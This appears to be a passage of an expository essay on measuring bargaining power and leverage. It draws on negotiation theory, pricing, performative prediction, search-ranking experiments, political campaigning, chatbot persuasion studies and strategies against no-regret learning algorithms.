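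The water agent is subject to anticipated reactions too. It does not offer $3.20, because the supplier would probably refuse, so the supplier has changed the agent's offer without doing anything. The agent's column of acceptance chances contains information about each side's power over the other.

### Getting a large share without causing it

Judging bargaining power by results can mislead, though economists often do so when the parties are dividing something like money. Görlach and Motz (2024) show this in *A General Measure of Bargaining Power for Non-cooperative Games* with an example in which two players divide a cake. With a probability of 0.9, player 1 gets all of it. Otherwise player 2 proposes a split, and if player 1 refuses it, neither gets anything. Player 2 proposes to keep the whole cake, and player 1, who has nothing to gain by refusing, accepts. On average player 1 gets 90%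 of the cake, but Görlach and Motz give this player a bargaining power of zero, because the result would be the same even if player 1 wanted player 2 to have it all.

*Bargaining power in the European Union* (Schneider, Finke and Bailer, 2010) uses the political theorist Brian Barry's distinction between power and luck to compare models of how the EU makes laws. An agent that measured its power by its past profits would confuse the two. A response function helps avoid this because it shows how much of the result depends on the agent's own moves.

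Görlach and Motz measure power by imagining that a player had another player's preferences and asking how much the outcome would change. They compare this change with the one a dictator could bring about. In one of their examples, two players try to agree on a number. Player 1 wants it to be as close as possible to 1, player 2 wants it as close as possible to 2, and if they don't agree it will be 2.5. Player 1 makes a single offer. Player 2 would accept 1.5 because it is no further from 2 than 2.5 is, so player 1 offers that. If player 1 had wanted 2, the outcome would have been 2, a change of 0.5. A dictator with the same change in preferences would have moved the outcome from 1 to 2, so player 1 has half a dictator's power.

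To calculate this, player 1 only needs to know which offers player 2 would accept. With that response function, player 1 can work out the best offer for any preferences it might have had. This doesn't work in the regulator's case, where the response depends on what the regulator believes about the company's preferences.

Changing one party at a time can also hide power that several parties have together. Görlach and Motz (2023) applied an earlier version of their measure to EU legislation from 2009 to 2019 in *A Generalized Measure of Bargaining Power, with an Application to EU Law-Making*. Measured individually, the European Parliament had the most influence. The Commission and the Council of Ministers often wanted similar things and could each block a law, so each one's veto made the other's redundant and both looked weak. Together they had far more influence than the Parliament. Two retailers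 that both refuse to stock a new bottle could underestimate their own power in the same way. If neither can bring the bottle to market by giving in alone, each will calculate that its refusal has no effect.

### Options, incentives and beliefs

M doesn't show how A changes B's behavior, which A can do in several ways. A can change B's options, as player 1 does in the number game. Player 2 would most like 2 but has to choose between 1.5 and 2.5, because player 1 decides what to offer. Baldwin describes a political version, in which people with influence keep an issue off the agenda so that nobody can vote on it. A can also leave B's options as they are and change B's incentives, as Dahl does when he threatens to fail Jones. Or A can change B's beliefs. A retailer might tell the water supplier that demand will collapse next year, to make a low offer look better.

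Suppose the retailer could use any of these methods to raise the chance that the supplier accepts $3.20 from 20% to 60%. M would be 0.4 in each case, but the methods would stop working for different reasons. Control over the options works until the supplier finds another buyer. A promised bonus works as long as the retailer can pay it and the supplier trusts the retailer to pay. The story about demand works until the supplier checks the figures, and if the story is a lie, the supplier may not believe the next one. An agent that knows only the two percentages can't tell when its influence will end, and a manager who sees only those percentages can't tell whether the agent is bargaining fairly or lying.

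Some theorists would not call all of these power. Samuel and Zelditch, like Harsanyi, reserve the word for control over rewards and penalties. They treat persuasion separately because it works differently. Under this narrower definition, a difference between two forecasts might measure power, persuasion or both, and the agent would have to know the method of influence to tell which. The third step of the argument needs a broad definition like Dahl's, under which any change in behavior that A brings about counts as power.

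### What kind of power a response function describes

If its forecasts are accurate and describe what the agent's moves would cause, a response function measures the agent's power over a particular actor's behavior, by particular means and in particular circumstances. For power in this sense, the second and third steps hold. An agent can know that it has this power without knowing how well the power would survive a change of circumstances, how it works, or where it comes from. Dahl thought that a full description of power should include its base, meaning the resources its holder can draw on. In his example, his power over Jones, a student, came from his right to fail him. An agent could learn from experience that threatening to fail Jones works without learning about this right, and would then be surprised when the threat stopped working at the end of the course.

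Such measurements don't add up to a single figure for how powerful someone is. Dahl could get ten students to come to an exam on a Friday afternoon when they would rather have left town. The New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the legal limit. He thought nobody could say whether he or the police had more power without first deciding that the two cases were comparable. In his ranking of senators, Senator Byrd was in the top group on taxes and the economy and in the bottom group on foreign policy. Likewise, the water agent's forecasts for one supplier may be no guide to influencing another.

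## Leverage in negotiating, selling, lobbying and campaigning

People who influence others for a living seldom describe their work as estimating their own power. A negotiator wants to know how low the other side will go, a shop owner how many customers a price increase will lose, a lobbyist what a ministry will do about a draft rule, and a campaign manager which doors are worth knocking on. According to the argument from prediction, all of them are measuring their leverage, even if they don't call it that. This is almost literally true of the campaign manager, but the others usually estimate something they still have to convert into leverage, and it is easy to get that step wrong.

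### Two people and one price

Suppose a seller will take $60 or more for a machine and a buyer will pay up to $100. Any price in between is better for both than no deal, and their gains always total $40. Best responses alone don't determine how they split that $40. A seller who is sure the buyer will never go above $65 does best to accept $65, while a buyer who is sure the seller will never go below $95 does best to pay $95.

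The mathematician John Nash proposed a solution in 1950. He measured each party's gain from what it would get without an agreement, which he called the status quo and others call the disagreement point. The parties then choose the deal that makes the product of their gains as large as possible. Here the product is

(price − 60) × (100 − price)

and it is largest at a price of $80, which gives each party $20. Nash derived his formula from four axioms. As Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, explains, two of them are enough in a simple case like this one: the parties don't waste any of the gain, and swapping their labels makes no difference.

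In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein modeled the offers and refusals that Nash's axioms leave out, and his model gives almost the same price. The parties take turns making offers, and each refusal delays the deal. Suppose each delay reduces the deal's value by a tenth. A seller who makes the first offer must leave the buyer as much as the buyer could get by refusing and making the next offer. The buyer would then be in the seller's present position, with a deal worth 10% less. If x is the share that the party making the offer keeps, then x = 1 − 0.9x, so x is about 52.6% and the opening price is $81.05. The buyer accepts it at once. As the delays get shorter, the price approaches $80.

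In this model, a more patient party gets a larger share. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) shows that when offers follow each other quickly, the parties' shares depend on how fast each one's gains lose value with time. If the seller's gains lose value twice as fast as the buyer's, the seller gets only a third of the $40, and the price falls to $73.33.

A negotiator therefore has to estimate the other side's limit and impatience. Both would be the same if the negotiator did not exist, so neither is leverage. Together with the negotiator's own limit and impatience, they determine which offers the other side will accept. In the example with 10% delays, a seller who knows all four can work out that the buyer will accept $81 and refuse $82. The seller can then calculate their leverage from this response function by subtraction.

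### A buyer who can go elsewhere

Now suppose that another dealer has a machine that would leave the buyer $30 better off than buying nothing. That $30 gain is the buyer's outside option, which is what the buyer gets by leaving the negotiation and dealing elsewhere. Economists have often used outside options as the disagreement point in Nash's formula. The product of the gains is then (price − 60) × (70 − price), which is largest at a price of $65.

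The economists Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton found a different rule by analyzing the haggling step by step. In their model, an outside option affects the deal only if it is better than what its holder would get without it. Without the other dealer, the buyer would pay $80 and gain $20. If the other dealer's offer is worth $30 to the buyer, the seller has to match it by lowering the price to $70. If it is worth only $10, the price stays at $80, because the seller has no reason to believe the buyer would give up $20 to get $10.

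| Value of the buyer's outside option | Price with the option as disagreement point | Price under the outside-option rule |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $80 | $80 |
| $10 | $75 | $80 |
| $20 | $70 | $80 |
| $30 | $65 | $70 |
| $40 | $60 | $60 |

In the middle column, each extra dollar of value in the buyer's outside option lowers the price by 50 cents. In the right-hand column, the first $20 of value has no effect, and each dollar after that lowers the price by $1. A buyer with an outside option worth $10 might be able to find one worth $20 by spending $3 on a search. The search would bring a net gain of $2 if the middle column is correct, but a loss of $3 if the right-hand column is. The same resources therefore give the buyer different amounts of leverage in the two cases.

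Which column applies depends on when the buyer would get the $30. According to Binmore and colleagues, the disagreement point should be what the parties get while they are deadlocked. In wage talks during a strike, for example, it is what each side lives on until the strike ends. The price is $65 if our buyer can rent a machine throughout the talks and renting indefinitely would be worth $30. It is also $65 if the parties are hurrying mainly because an accident might end the talks and send the buyer to the other dealer. It is $70 if the buyer gets the $30 only by choosing to walk out.

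The rule has some experimental support. In *An Outside Option Experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989), people bargained with outside options, and the rule predicted the outcomes well compared with the older use of Nash's formula. But the rule assumes that a party can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer, as in a bazaar, so the other side always has a last chance to save the deal. If people can also leave when the other side refuses *their* offer, as when they hang up the telephone, they may be able to present an offer as final. In theory, whoever makes the first offer then gets much more. *Opting Out* (Sloof, 2005) tested this prediction in the laboratory and found that it held after allowing for the many participants who disliked unequal outcomes.

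With more than two parties, the rule needs more assumptions. Suppose the seller faces two buyers, one willing to pay $100 and the other $90. The rule predicts that very patient parties will agree on $90, since the seller could get nearly that much from the second buyer. Abreu and Manea prove in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle* that any price from $80 to $100 can occur if the parties hold suitable expectations about how everyone will react to a failed negotiation. The rule's prediction holds again under further conditions, including that the seller never approaches a buyer hoping the talks will fail.

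An outside option can even hurt the party that has it. Wickelgren's *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining* models a sale in which buyers who don't value the good highly show this by delaying their answers. If the seller can break off the talks and sell on the open market, these buyers have less room to delay. Eager buyers then no longer accept every offer at once, and the seller ends up worse off. An agent that measured its leverage by listing its alternatives would count this option as a strength unless it also predicted how the buyers would respond.

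### Threats and burned bridges

In a second paper, from 1953, Nash no longer took the disagreement point as given but let the parties choose it by committing in advance to what they will do if they fail to agree. Suppose the seller also services the buyer's older machines, and that stopping would cost the seller $5 and the buyer $15. If the seller commits to stopping unless they reach a deal, Nash's formula gives a price of $85 instead of $80. The seller gains half the difference between the two losses, so a threat that hurt both sides equally would not change the price.

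So an agent choosing a threat has to estimate how much harm it can do and how much it would lose by doing so. The previous section described power over someone's welfare that didn't affect what they did. A believable threat turns that kind of power into power over behavior. Making the threat believable is difficult because, once the talks have failed, the seller would rather not lose $5 by carrying it out.

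Being tough is risky even without a specific threat. In Rasmusen's model, each party chooses how tough to be, and more toughness brings a larger share but also a higher chance that the talks collapse. Whoever has the larger share has more to lose from a collapse and so less reason to be tough. The two therefore end up equally tough and split the gain evenly, but in his first example half of all negotiations fail. An agent in this situation needs to predict both its share and the risk of collapse at each level of toughness.

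In *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that in bargaining "weakness is often strength", and that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself.

His example is a buyer who wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. Saying that he won't pay more is useless if the seller knows what the house is worth to him. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he loses $5,000 if he pays more. The bet makes his claim true, because any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. The seller can take $16,000 or keep the house.

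The same tactic appears in ordinary negotiations. A union leader who wants $2 an hour and expects an offer of $1.60 may persuade the members that anything much below $2 would be a betrayal. Management then faces a leader who would lose the job by accepting less. A government can point to a law that its legislature will not meet in time to change. A company can send a representative whose instructions nobody can change. It could presumably do the same with negotiating software by setting a price ceiling and showing it to the supplier.

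Schelling lists several ways a buyer's commitment can fail. The seller has to see and understand it, or the buyer has given up flexibility for nothing. The seller might also find the person who took the buyer's bet and pay for the buyer's release. Or the seller may have made a commitment too. If the buyer has committed to paying no more than $16,000 and the seller to accepting no less than $19,000, there is no sale, even though both would have preferred one.

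The buyer gained leverage by making a bet that removed some of his other moves. The bet was also a move, and it affected the seller more than any offer the buyer could have made because it changed the seller's response function. The seller could previously refuse $16,000 and expect a better offer, but the bet ruled out any better offer. An agent that counts only prices as moves could predict the response to every price and still miss most of its leverage.

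### Setting a price for thousands of customers

A shop doesn't haggle with each customer. It posts a price and lets people decide, so what it needs to predict is how total sales depend on that price. Economists describe this with the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. The price that earns the most satisfies the Lerner rule, named after the economist Abba Lerner:

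(price − cost) / price = 1 / elasticity

Here cost means the cost of one more item. If that cost is $10 and the elasticity is 3, the best price is $15. To see why, suppose the shop raises the price by 1%, or 15 cents. It earns 15 cents more on each item it sells but loses 3% of its sales, each of which would have made a $5 profit. That loss also averages 15 cents per item, so the shop gains nothing. The best price would be $20 with an elasticity of 2 and $12 with an elasticity of 6.

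Elasticity comes from the same subtraction as Dahl's measure of power, since it compares sales at one price with sales at another. But a large elasticity limits the shop's markup. Lerner measured monopoly power by the left side of the formula, the markup as a share of the price. By that measure, a shop facing an elasticity of 6 has a third of the power of one facing an elasticity of 2. It has more power by Dahl's measure, because a small change in its price has a larger effect on what people buy.

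The two measures disagree because the shop wants its customers both to buy and to pay a lot. A shop with very price-sensitive customers can easily attract more of them with a discount, but it already sells so close to cost that it earns little from each one. If it raises the price, they leave. So elasticity measures how strongly the shop's price changes affect its customers, and an agent that sets prices well by this rule must have an estimate of it. High elasticity gives the shop more leverage to get customers to buy but less to get them to pay more.

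### Predictions that change what they predict

An online platform affects people through its predictions as well as its prices. If a video service predicts that someone will like a video, it displays the video more prominently, which makes the person more likely to watch it. If a traffic service predicts an empty road, drivers take that road and fill it. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded from such effects that economic forecasting was impossible. Others showed in 1954 that a published forecast can still come true as long as the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) surveys the branch of machine learning that now studies performativity, the influence of a prediction on its own target.

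Suppose the chance that a viewer watches a certain video is 20% plus 0.6 times the chance the video service predicts. If the service predicts 30%, then 38% of viewers watch. The service updates its prediction to 38%, and now 42.8% watch. After more updates, the prediction settles at 50%, and 50% watch. Researchers call this a performatively stable prediction, because the data it produces give the service no reason to change it.

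The service could still make smaller errors. The error here is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the viewer watches and 0 if not. If the service predicts 50% for everyone, each viewer is equally likely to watch or not, and the average error is 0.25. If it predicts 100% for everyone, 80% of viewers watch and the average error falls to 0.20. The 100% prediction is wrong about one viewer in five, but it makes viewers easier to predict because it leads more of them to watch.

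Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide a model's performance into two parts to show what has happened:

new error = error on today's viewers + change in error because the viewers change

They call reducing the first part learning and reducing the second steering. For the original viewers, a prediction of 100% would have had an error of 0.50, twice that of the old prediction. The change in the viewers then lowered the error by 0.30, to 0.20. So the service got worse at learning but more than made up for it by steering. To find this solution, it had to act like a Stackelberg leader and account for the viewers' reaction when choosing its prediction.

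How much a firm can gain from steering depends on how far it can move people. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, in *Performative Power*, define a measure of this:

P = max over actions f of the average, over all users u, of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is what user u does now, z_f(u) is what u would do if the firm took action f, dist is any measure of the difference between the two, and E is the expected value. The firm's performative power is the largest average change that any of its available actions would cause. This definition closely resembles Dahl's but leaves out the direction of the change. A video service that could drive away half its viewers with a bad update would have a lot of performative power, although it would not want to use it that way. In the terms used here, the formula measures influence, and the firm's leverage is the part of that influence that serves its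 purposes.

The paper also proves that accounting for people's reactions can improve a firm's predictions by at most a fixed multiple of P. A firm with no performative power can do no better than fit its model to existing data. Hardt and colleagues compare such a firm to a price taker, which is too small to affect the market price. This result quantifies one condition for the argument's first step, that the others' reaction must be large enough to matter.

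"Performative Power" models a market in which a monopoly has the most performative power, meaning the ability to change how its users behave. Being able to treat each user differently increases this power. Outside options reduce it, just as they reduce a seller's leverage over a buyer, and two firms that offer perfect substitutes have no performative power.

### How far a search engine can move its users

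In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favoring its own price-comparison service in search results. Google had moved rival services down the page, often by several places, and displayed its own in eye-catching boxes at the top. Much of the case depended on how many clicks a website loses when it moves down the page. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024.

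*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured how the order of search results affects clicks, without help from Google. A browser extension randomly rearranged results before users saw them. Over up to five months of everyday searches, 85 people using it made 56,971 clicks, nearly all of them on Google. When the extension swapped the first two results, the share of clicks going to the result Google had ranked first fell from 43% to 24%. When it swapped the first and third, that share fell by 27 percentage points, to well under half its original level.

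On pages that also had shopping boxes, the researchers estimated that adding the ads and boxes and moving the top result down one place together cut that result's clicks by 66%. This figure is less certain than the others because such pages made up only 3.2% of the data.

The random swaps matter because ordinary click records can't separate the effect of a result's position from the effect of its quality. In every arrangement the researchers tried, the first result got the most clicks on average. A company that judged its search rankings only by those clicks would conclude that almost any ranking was right. But Google's usual first result got more clicks in the top position than other results did there, so the ranking also reflected what users wanted.

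The 85 participants were acquaintances and other people the researchers approached directly, and a larger sample might give somewhat different numbers, though the Commission had reported a similar effect for British users. A more important limitation is that the experiment measured brief changes that users hardly noticed. The Commission's investigation included an experiment on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, that had to stop after a week because the rearranged results were noticeably worse. An engine that kept demoting good results would presumably lose users, so it has more leverage over a single click than over which search engine people use next year.

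In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) randomly chose some of 1,065 American participants and, for two weeks, hid the AI-written summaries that Google often places above its search results. For searches that triggered a summary, people clicked on 0.61 ordinary results per search without it and 0.38 with it, a drop of 38%. Hiding the summaries did not change how often people searched or how satisfied they were with their searches. Google's decision to show summaries thus has a large effect on other websites' traffic but, at least over two weeks, hardly any on users' loyalty to Google. An agent managing the search page would need to estimate its effect on traffic separately from its effect on loyalty.

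### Inspectors, rules and the threat to leave

Companies also have to predict how governments will respond to them, usually with much less data. Inspections are the simplest case. If a food regulator chooses plants by lottery, a company only needs to forecast how often its turn will come. If the regulator follows up complaints, the chance of an inspection depends on what the company does. Suppose skipping a cleaning step would save $50,000 and the fine is $400,000. With a 10% chance of inspection, the expected fine is $40,000, and skipping the step seems to pay. But if skipping it leads to complaints that raise the chance to 20%, the expected fine is $80,000. Even a company that cared only about money would get this wrong if it used last year's inspection rate.

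When a government is considering a new rule, the company has to compare what the government would adopt if the company lobbied with what it would adopt if the company kept quiet. The difference is the company's leverage in Dahl's sense, but nobody can observe both outcomes. Google's 2021 dispute with Australia shows how hard the comparison can be.

The Australian government was planning a law to make Google and Facebook bargain with news publishers over payment for news. If they could not agree, an arbitrator would choose between the two sides' final offers. In Nash's terms, the law would change the disagreement point, because publishers who failed to reach a deal could expect an arbitrator's likely award instead of no payment. In January, the head of Google's Australian business told a Senate committee that if the law passed in its current form, the company would have no real choice but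 to withdraw its search engine from the country.

To judge what this threat could achieve, Google had to estimate how badly Australians would miss its search engine and whether the government would believe that Google would give up its Australian revenue. It also had to consider the government's alternatives to Google. Microsoft soon supported the law publicly and offered to expand Bing in Australia, which made losing Google less frightening. The prime minister, Scott Morrison, said that Australia did not respond to threats.

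Parliament passed the law in February with amendments, one of which required the government to consider a platform's existing deals with publishers before applying the law to it. Google signed deals with several large publishers and stayed. We can't tell from the outcome how much of the change was due to Google's threat, because Facebook had blocked news on its Australian service that month, and the government announced the amendments after negotiating with Facebook. Google's deals may have mattered too.

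Lobbyists have to estimate their leverage mostly from what they understand about the people involved, such as what a minister fears and which promises the minister has made in public. They have few chances to test it, whereas a search engine can try thousands of arrangements a day and count the clicks. A company can threaten to leave a country perhaps once, and doing so changes how the government will treat its later threats. An explicit model of other people therefore seems hardest to avoid in this kind of work.

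### Voters who will and voters who might

Political campaigns come closest to calculating leverage directly. *Political Campaigns and Big Data* (Nickerson and Rogers, 2014) describes how American campaigns score individual citizens on how likely they are to take actions such as voting, and on how likely they are to support a candidate. A third kind of score predicts how a particular form of contact from the campaign will change a person's support.

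A support score forecasts what a person will do, while a score for change forecasts how they will respond to the campaign. Suppose a campaign can visit 1,000 people. It could choose sure supporters, each with a 0.9 chance of voting for its candidate whether or not anyone visits. They provide 900 expected votes, but the visits add none. Or it could choose people whose chance rises from 0.50 to 0.55 after a visit. They provide 550 expected votes, 50 of which come from the visits. The 0.05 increase is Dahl's M, the chance of a response with the action minus the chance without it.

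Strong supporters are worth visiting if they might not vote. Suppose 90% of them would choose the campaign's candidate and 10% the opponent, and a visit raises each person's chance of voting from 40% to 45%. Each visit then adds an average of 0.05 × (0.9 − 0.1), or 0.04 votes, to the candidate's lead. Raising the chance that someone who is sure to vote will choose the candidate from 50% to 55% adds 0.10 votes, because the opponent loses what the candidate gains. A campaign that wants to use its volunteers well has to make such comparisons for thousands of people.

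A campaign can estimate the effect of its contacts by contacting a random part of a group and later comparing those people with the rest. The estimate may not stay accurate, since the effect of a visit also depends on which other groups have already contacted the voter. Nickerson and Rogers point out that allied organizations that score voters similarly will tend to pick the same people. The blog Conversable Economist (2014) quotes their warning that some citizens may hear from many groups while nearly every campaign ignores others. Better predictions about individual voters can therefore make each organization's contacts less useful.

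A campaign can have good scores without knowing how much they helped. Nickerson was the director of experiments in the analytics department of Barack Obama's 2012 campaign. When The Intercept (2015) asked him whether anyone could quantify what big data had added, he said no. The campaign had estimates of its leverage over individual voters, but he could not turn them into a figure for its effect on the election.

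### What chatbots can do to opinions

Chatbots have made the effect of political contact easier to measure, because researchers can give thousands of people comparable conversations. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports that in American trials, about six minutes with a chatbot moved support for a presidential candidate by nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI can also persuade people better than human experts do in written conversations.

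Persuading voters may require less knowledge of individuals than one would expect. Argyle and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of AI persuasion and found that neither tailoring messages to the recipient nor letting people discuss them with the AI worked much better than one generic message. If that holds widely, an agent that knows only the average effect of its best message on the public has most of the leverage available to it, and could do without a model of how each voter would respond.

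It also matters whether the persuader is trying to weaken a belief or strengthen it. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations with an AI made people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, but there was no sign that an AI could strengthen those beliefs when it tried. This gives campaigns another reason not to spend effort on making firm supporters more committed.

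People also seem harder to persuade when they know that a chatbot is trying to persuade them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment on 60 British policy issues in which disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive. The researchers chose issues on which chatbots had been especially persuasive before, so the size of the reduction may differ on other issues. An agent that learned how much it influences people from those who did not know its purpose could therefore overestimate its leverage over people who do.

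These experiments also begin with people who have agreed to take part, whereas a campaign has to find people who will listen. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts both whether voters receive a message and whether they accept it. If a chatbot moved everyone who talked to it by 10 points, but only 2% of voters would talk to it, it would move average opinion by 0.2 points. An advertisement that moved its viewers by half a point and reached 60% of voters would move average opinion by 0.3 points.

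Even offering a conversation may lose a campaign support. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked people in the United States and Britain to judge different kinds of campaign outreach. They report that people judged outreach more negatively when it tried to persuade, and also when it used AI. A campaign that measured only the opinions of people who finished the conversation would miss any support it lost among those who resented being approached.

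## What an agent loses by ignoring its own influence

A campaign that doesn't count the voters it annoys has misjudged part of its influence. An agent could ignore all of its influence and forecast other people's behavior like the weather, as something it can't affect. Its forecasts might still be excellent, and in some games it would lose nothing. In other games, an opponent who understood the agent could take almost everything from it.

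### Games of pure conflict

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails at the same moment. One wins a dollar from the other if the coins match and loses a dollar if they differ. A player who decides by tossing the coin breaks even on average, whatever the opponent does. This player doesn't need to predict the opponent and could even explain the method beforehand without doing worse.

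Matching pennies is a zero-sum game, so one player's gain is always the other's loss. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves, each player has a safe strategy like the coin toss. It guarantees an average result, called the value of the game, and a careful opponent can prevent the player from averaging more. A Stackelberg leader therefore has no advantage in these games, because announcing a mix of moves in advance can secure at most the value.

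Poker programs succeeded this way. In 2015, researchers at the University of Alberta presented Cepheus, which played the fixed-bet game of two-player limit hold'em so close to equilibrium that a lifetime of play would not be enough to beat it with statistical confidence. Two years later, Carnegie Mellon University's Libratus beat four professionals over 120,000 hands of the no-limit version. Both programs developed their basic strategies by playing against themselves, not by studying their opponents' habits. Libratus did analyze the professionals' bets overnight, but to repair gaps in its own strategy. With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer comes with this guarantee, although the program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019.

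An agent that plays safe gives up what it could win from a predictable opponent. In matching pennies played for a dollar a round, if the opponent shows heads 60% of the time, a matcher who always shows heads wins 20 cents a round on average, while one who tosses a coin breaks even. Calculating the safe strategy also requires considering replies, though not those of any particular opponent, because it is the strategy with the best result against the most damaging reply.

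### One driver among thousands

An agent can also ignore its influence when it has hardly any. Commuters at rush hour can't work out how every other driver will reason. *Whither Game Theory* points out that they instead find roughly the best route by trial and error.

Suppose a trip over a bridge takes 15 minutes plus one minute for every 400 cars, and a trip through a tunnel always takes 30 minutes. With 4,000 cars on the bridge, crossing it takes 25 minutes. A driver who switches from the tunnel saves five minutes, less the 0.15 seconds that one more car adds. No other driver will change route because of 0.15 seconds, so the driver who switches can safely treat the traffic as fixed.

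A navigation service that applies the same reasoning to 4,000 tunnel drivers will send them all to the bridge. The bridge will then carry 8,000 cars and the trip will take 35 minutes, so each customer will lose five minutes instead of saving five. One actor's influence fades in a large population only if the actor is small and the others decide independently. Thousands of copies of the same software may meet neither condition.

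### A learner that looks only at its own record

In most negotiations, both sides can gain from a deal, and each has a noticeable effect on the other. A no-regret learner is at a disadvantage in such games because it treats its opponent's moves as given even when they were reactions to its own.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, studied how much an opponent can earn if it knows it is facing a no-regret learner. They compared this with the Stackelberg value, the most the opponent could earn per round by announcing a mix of moves and letting the learner best-respond to it. They proved that the opponent can get as close to this value as it likes over a long game, provided the learner has no move that some mix of its other moves always matches or beats.

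The opponent only has to play the leader's mix in every round, adjusted slightly so that the learner has a single best response. It doesn't have to announce anything. Any other reply lowers the learner's payoff by a fixed amount. If the learner kept making such replies in, say, 5% of rounds, its regret would grow in proportion to the length of the game, which the no-regret guarantee rules out. So the learner ends up giving the reply the opponent wants in nearly every round. The water company that loads its trucks in secret could use this method against a rival that learns. By bringing 45 pallets every night, it would teach the rival to bring 22.5, just as if the rival could count the trucks.

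Sometimes the opponent can do even better. In the following game, adapted from an example by Deng and colleagues, the opponent chooses the row and the learner the column. Each cell lists the opponent's payoff first, then the learner's.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent would like to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if it announces that it will play Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, and the opponent loses 2. If it announces Bottom half the time or less, its expected payoff is at most 0 whichever column the learner plays. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

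Now let the two play 1,000 rounds, and suppose the learner always plays the column that would have earned it the most so far. The opponent plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. The learner's decisions depend on these running totals:

| After round | Left would have earned | Mid would have earned | Right would have earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 |
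| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 |

The learner plays Left for the first 500 rounds. After the opponent switches, it keeps playing Left for about 50 more rounds because Left has built up a lead. It then switches to Right. Mid is now the best reply in every round, but it has 450 points to make up and catches up only at the end. The opponent collects 2 points in each of the last 450 rounds, for a total of 900, or an average of 0.9 per round over the whole game. In the original version, the learner's small payoff of 0.1 shrinks toward zero as the game gets longer, and the opponent's average approaches 1.

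The learner finishes with 0 points and no regret, since no single column played throughout would have earned more. Yet playing Mid in the last 450 rounds would have earned it 450 points and reduced the opponent's score by 900. The learner could not detect that its own long memory made the opponent's plan work.

This trick works against what Deng and colleagues call mean-based learners, which nearly always play the move with the best record. Several of the most common no-regret algorithms are mean-based. The trick fails against learners that also have no swap regret. Such a learner checks, for each of its moves, whether another would have done better in the rounds when it played that move. Here it would find that Mid beat Right in all 450 rounds in which the learner played Right. The opponent can't get more than the Stackelberg value from a learner like this, from a no-regret learner with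 only two moves, or from any no-regret learner in a zero-sum game. Checking each move separately therefore protects the learner from the worst exploitation without any model of its influence, but the opponent can still get the Stackelberg value.

The guarantee also weakens when there are several learners. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) describes a game in which two learners each earn a point whenever they coordinate, which they can do in two ways. A third player gains from only one of these, and the learners may settle on the other forever. In another of the paper's games, the two learners cycle through their moves and the third player loses a third of a point per round, although its Stackelberg value is zero even under pessimistic assumptions. The third player has only one move in both games, so it can't influence the learners. A leader facing several learners can count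 only on a lower value, which allows for the possibility that their moves become correlated in ways that hurt it.

### Why not teach instead?

If learners are so easy to lead, it seems odd that anyone would choose to be one. In *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games*, Schipper (2022) developed this idea into a theorem about a related class of learning rules. These rules are "uncoupled", meaning that each player's rule uses their own payoffs and everyone's past moves but not the other side's payoffs. The rules also lead to a Nash equilibrium in every game when both players follow them.

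Schipper's example is a duopoly with rounded profits, Rowena's first and Colin's second:

| | Colin produces little | Colin produces a medium amount |
|---|---|---|
| Rowena produces a medium amount | 16, 12 | 13, 13 |
| Rowena produces a lot | 15, 7 | 9, 6 |

Rowena earns more by producing a medium amount whatever Colin does, and Colin's best response is also a medium amount. If both follow the learning rule, they end up there and earn 13 each. If producing a lot brought Rowena 17 or 14 instead of 15 or 9, while Colin's payoffs stayed the same, she would produce a lot and Colin would learn to produce little. Colin's rule doesn't use her payoffs, so he responds to her output in the same way in both games. Rowena can therefore produce a lot in the real game too. Colin then cuts his output, and she earns 15 instead of 13, while he earns 7.

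Schipper concludes from this that no uncoupled rule that leads to Nash equilibrium in every game is a best response to itself, if players choose their rules by their long-run payoffs averaged over all games. A player whose opponent uses such a rule does better to teach the opponent than to adopt the rule too, and can secure at least the Stackelberg leader's payoff on average. The theorem doesn't cover many no-regret learners, because they don't reach a Nash equilibrium in every game. But Schipper extends it to rules that lead to correlated equilibria, a looser kind of equilibrium that some no-regret learners reach when they play each other.

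Some games are exceptions, which Schipper calls "strategically trivial". In some of these, each player can find a good move by discarding moves that are never better than another. In others, one outcome is best for everybody, so nobody has a reason to teach anything else. Buying and selling belongs to neither group, because buyers and sellers want different prices.

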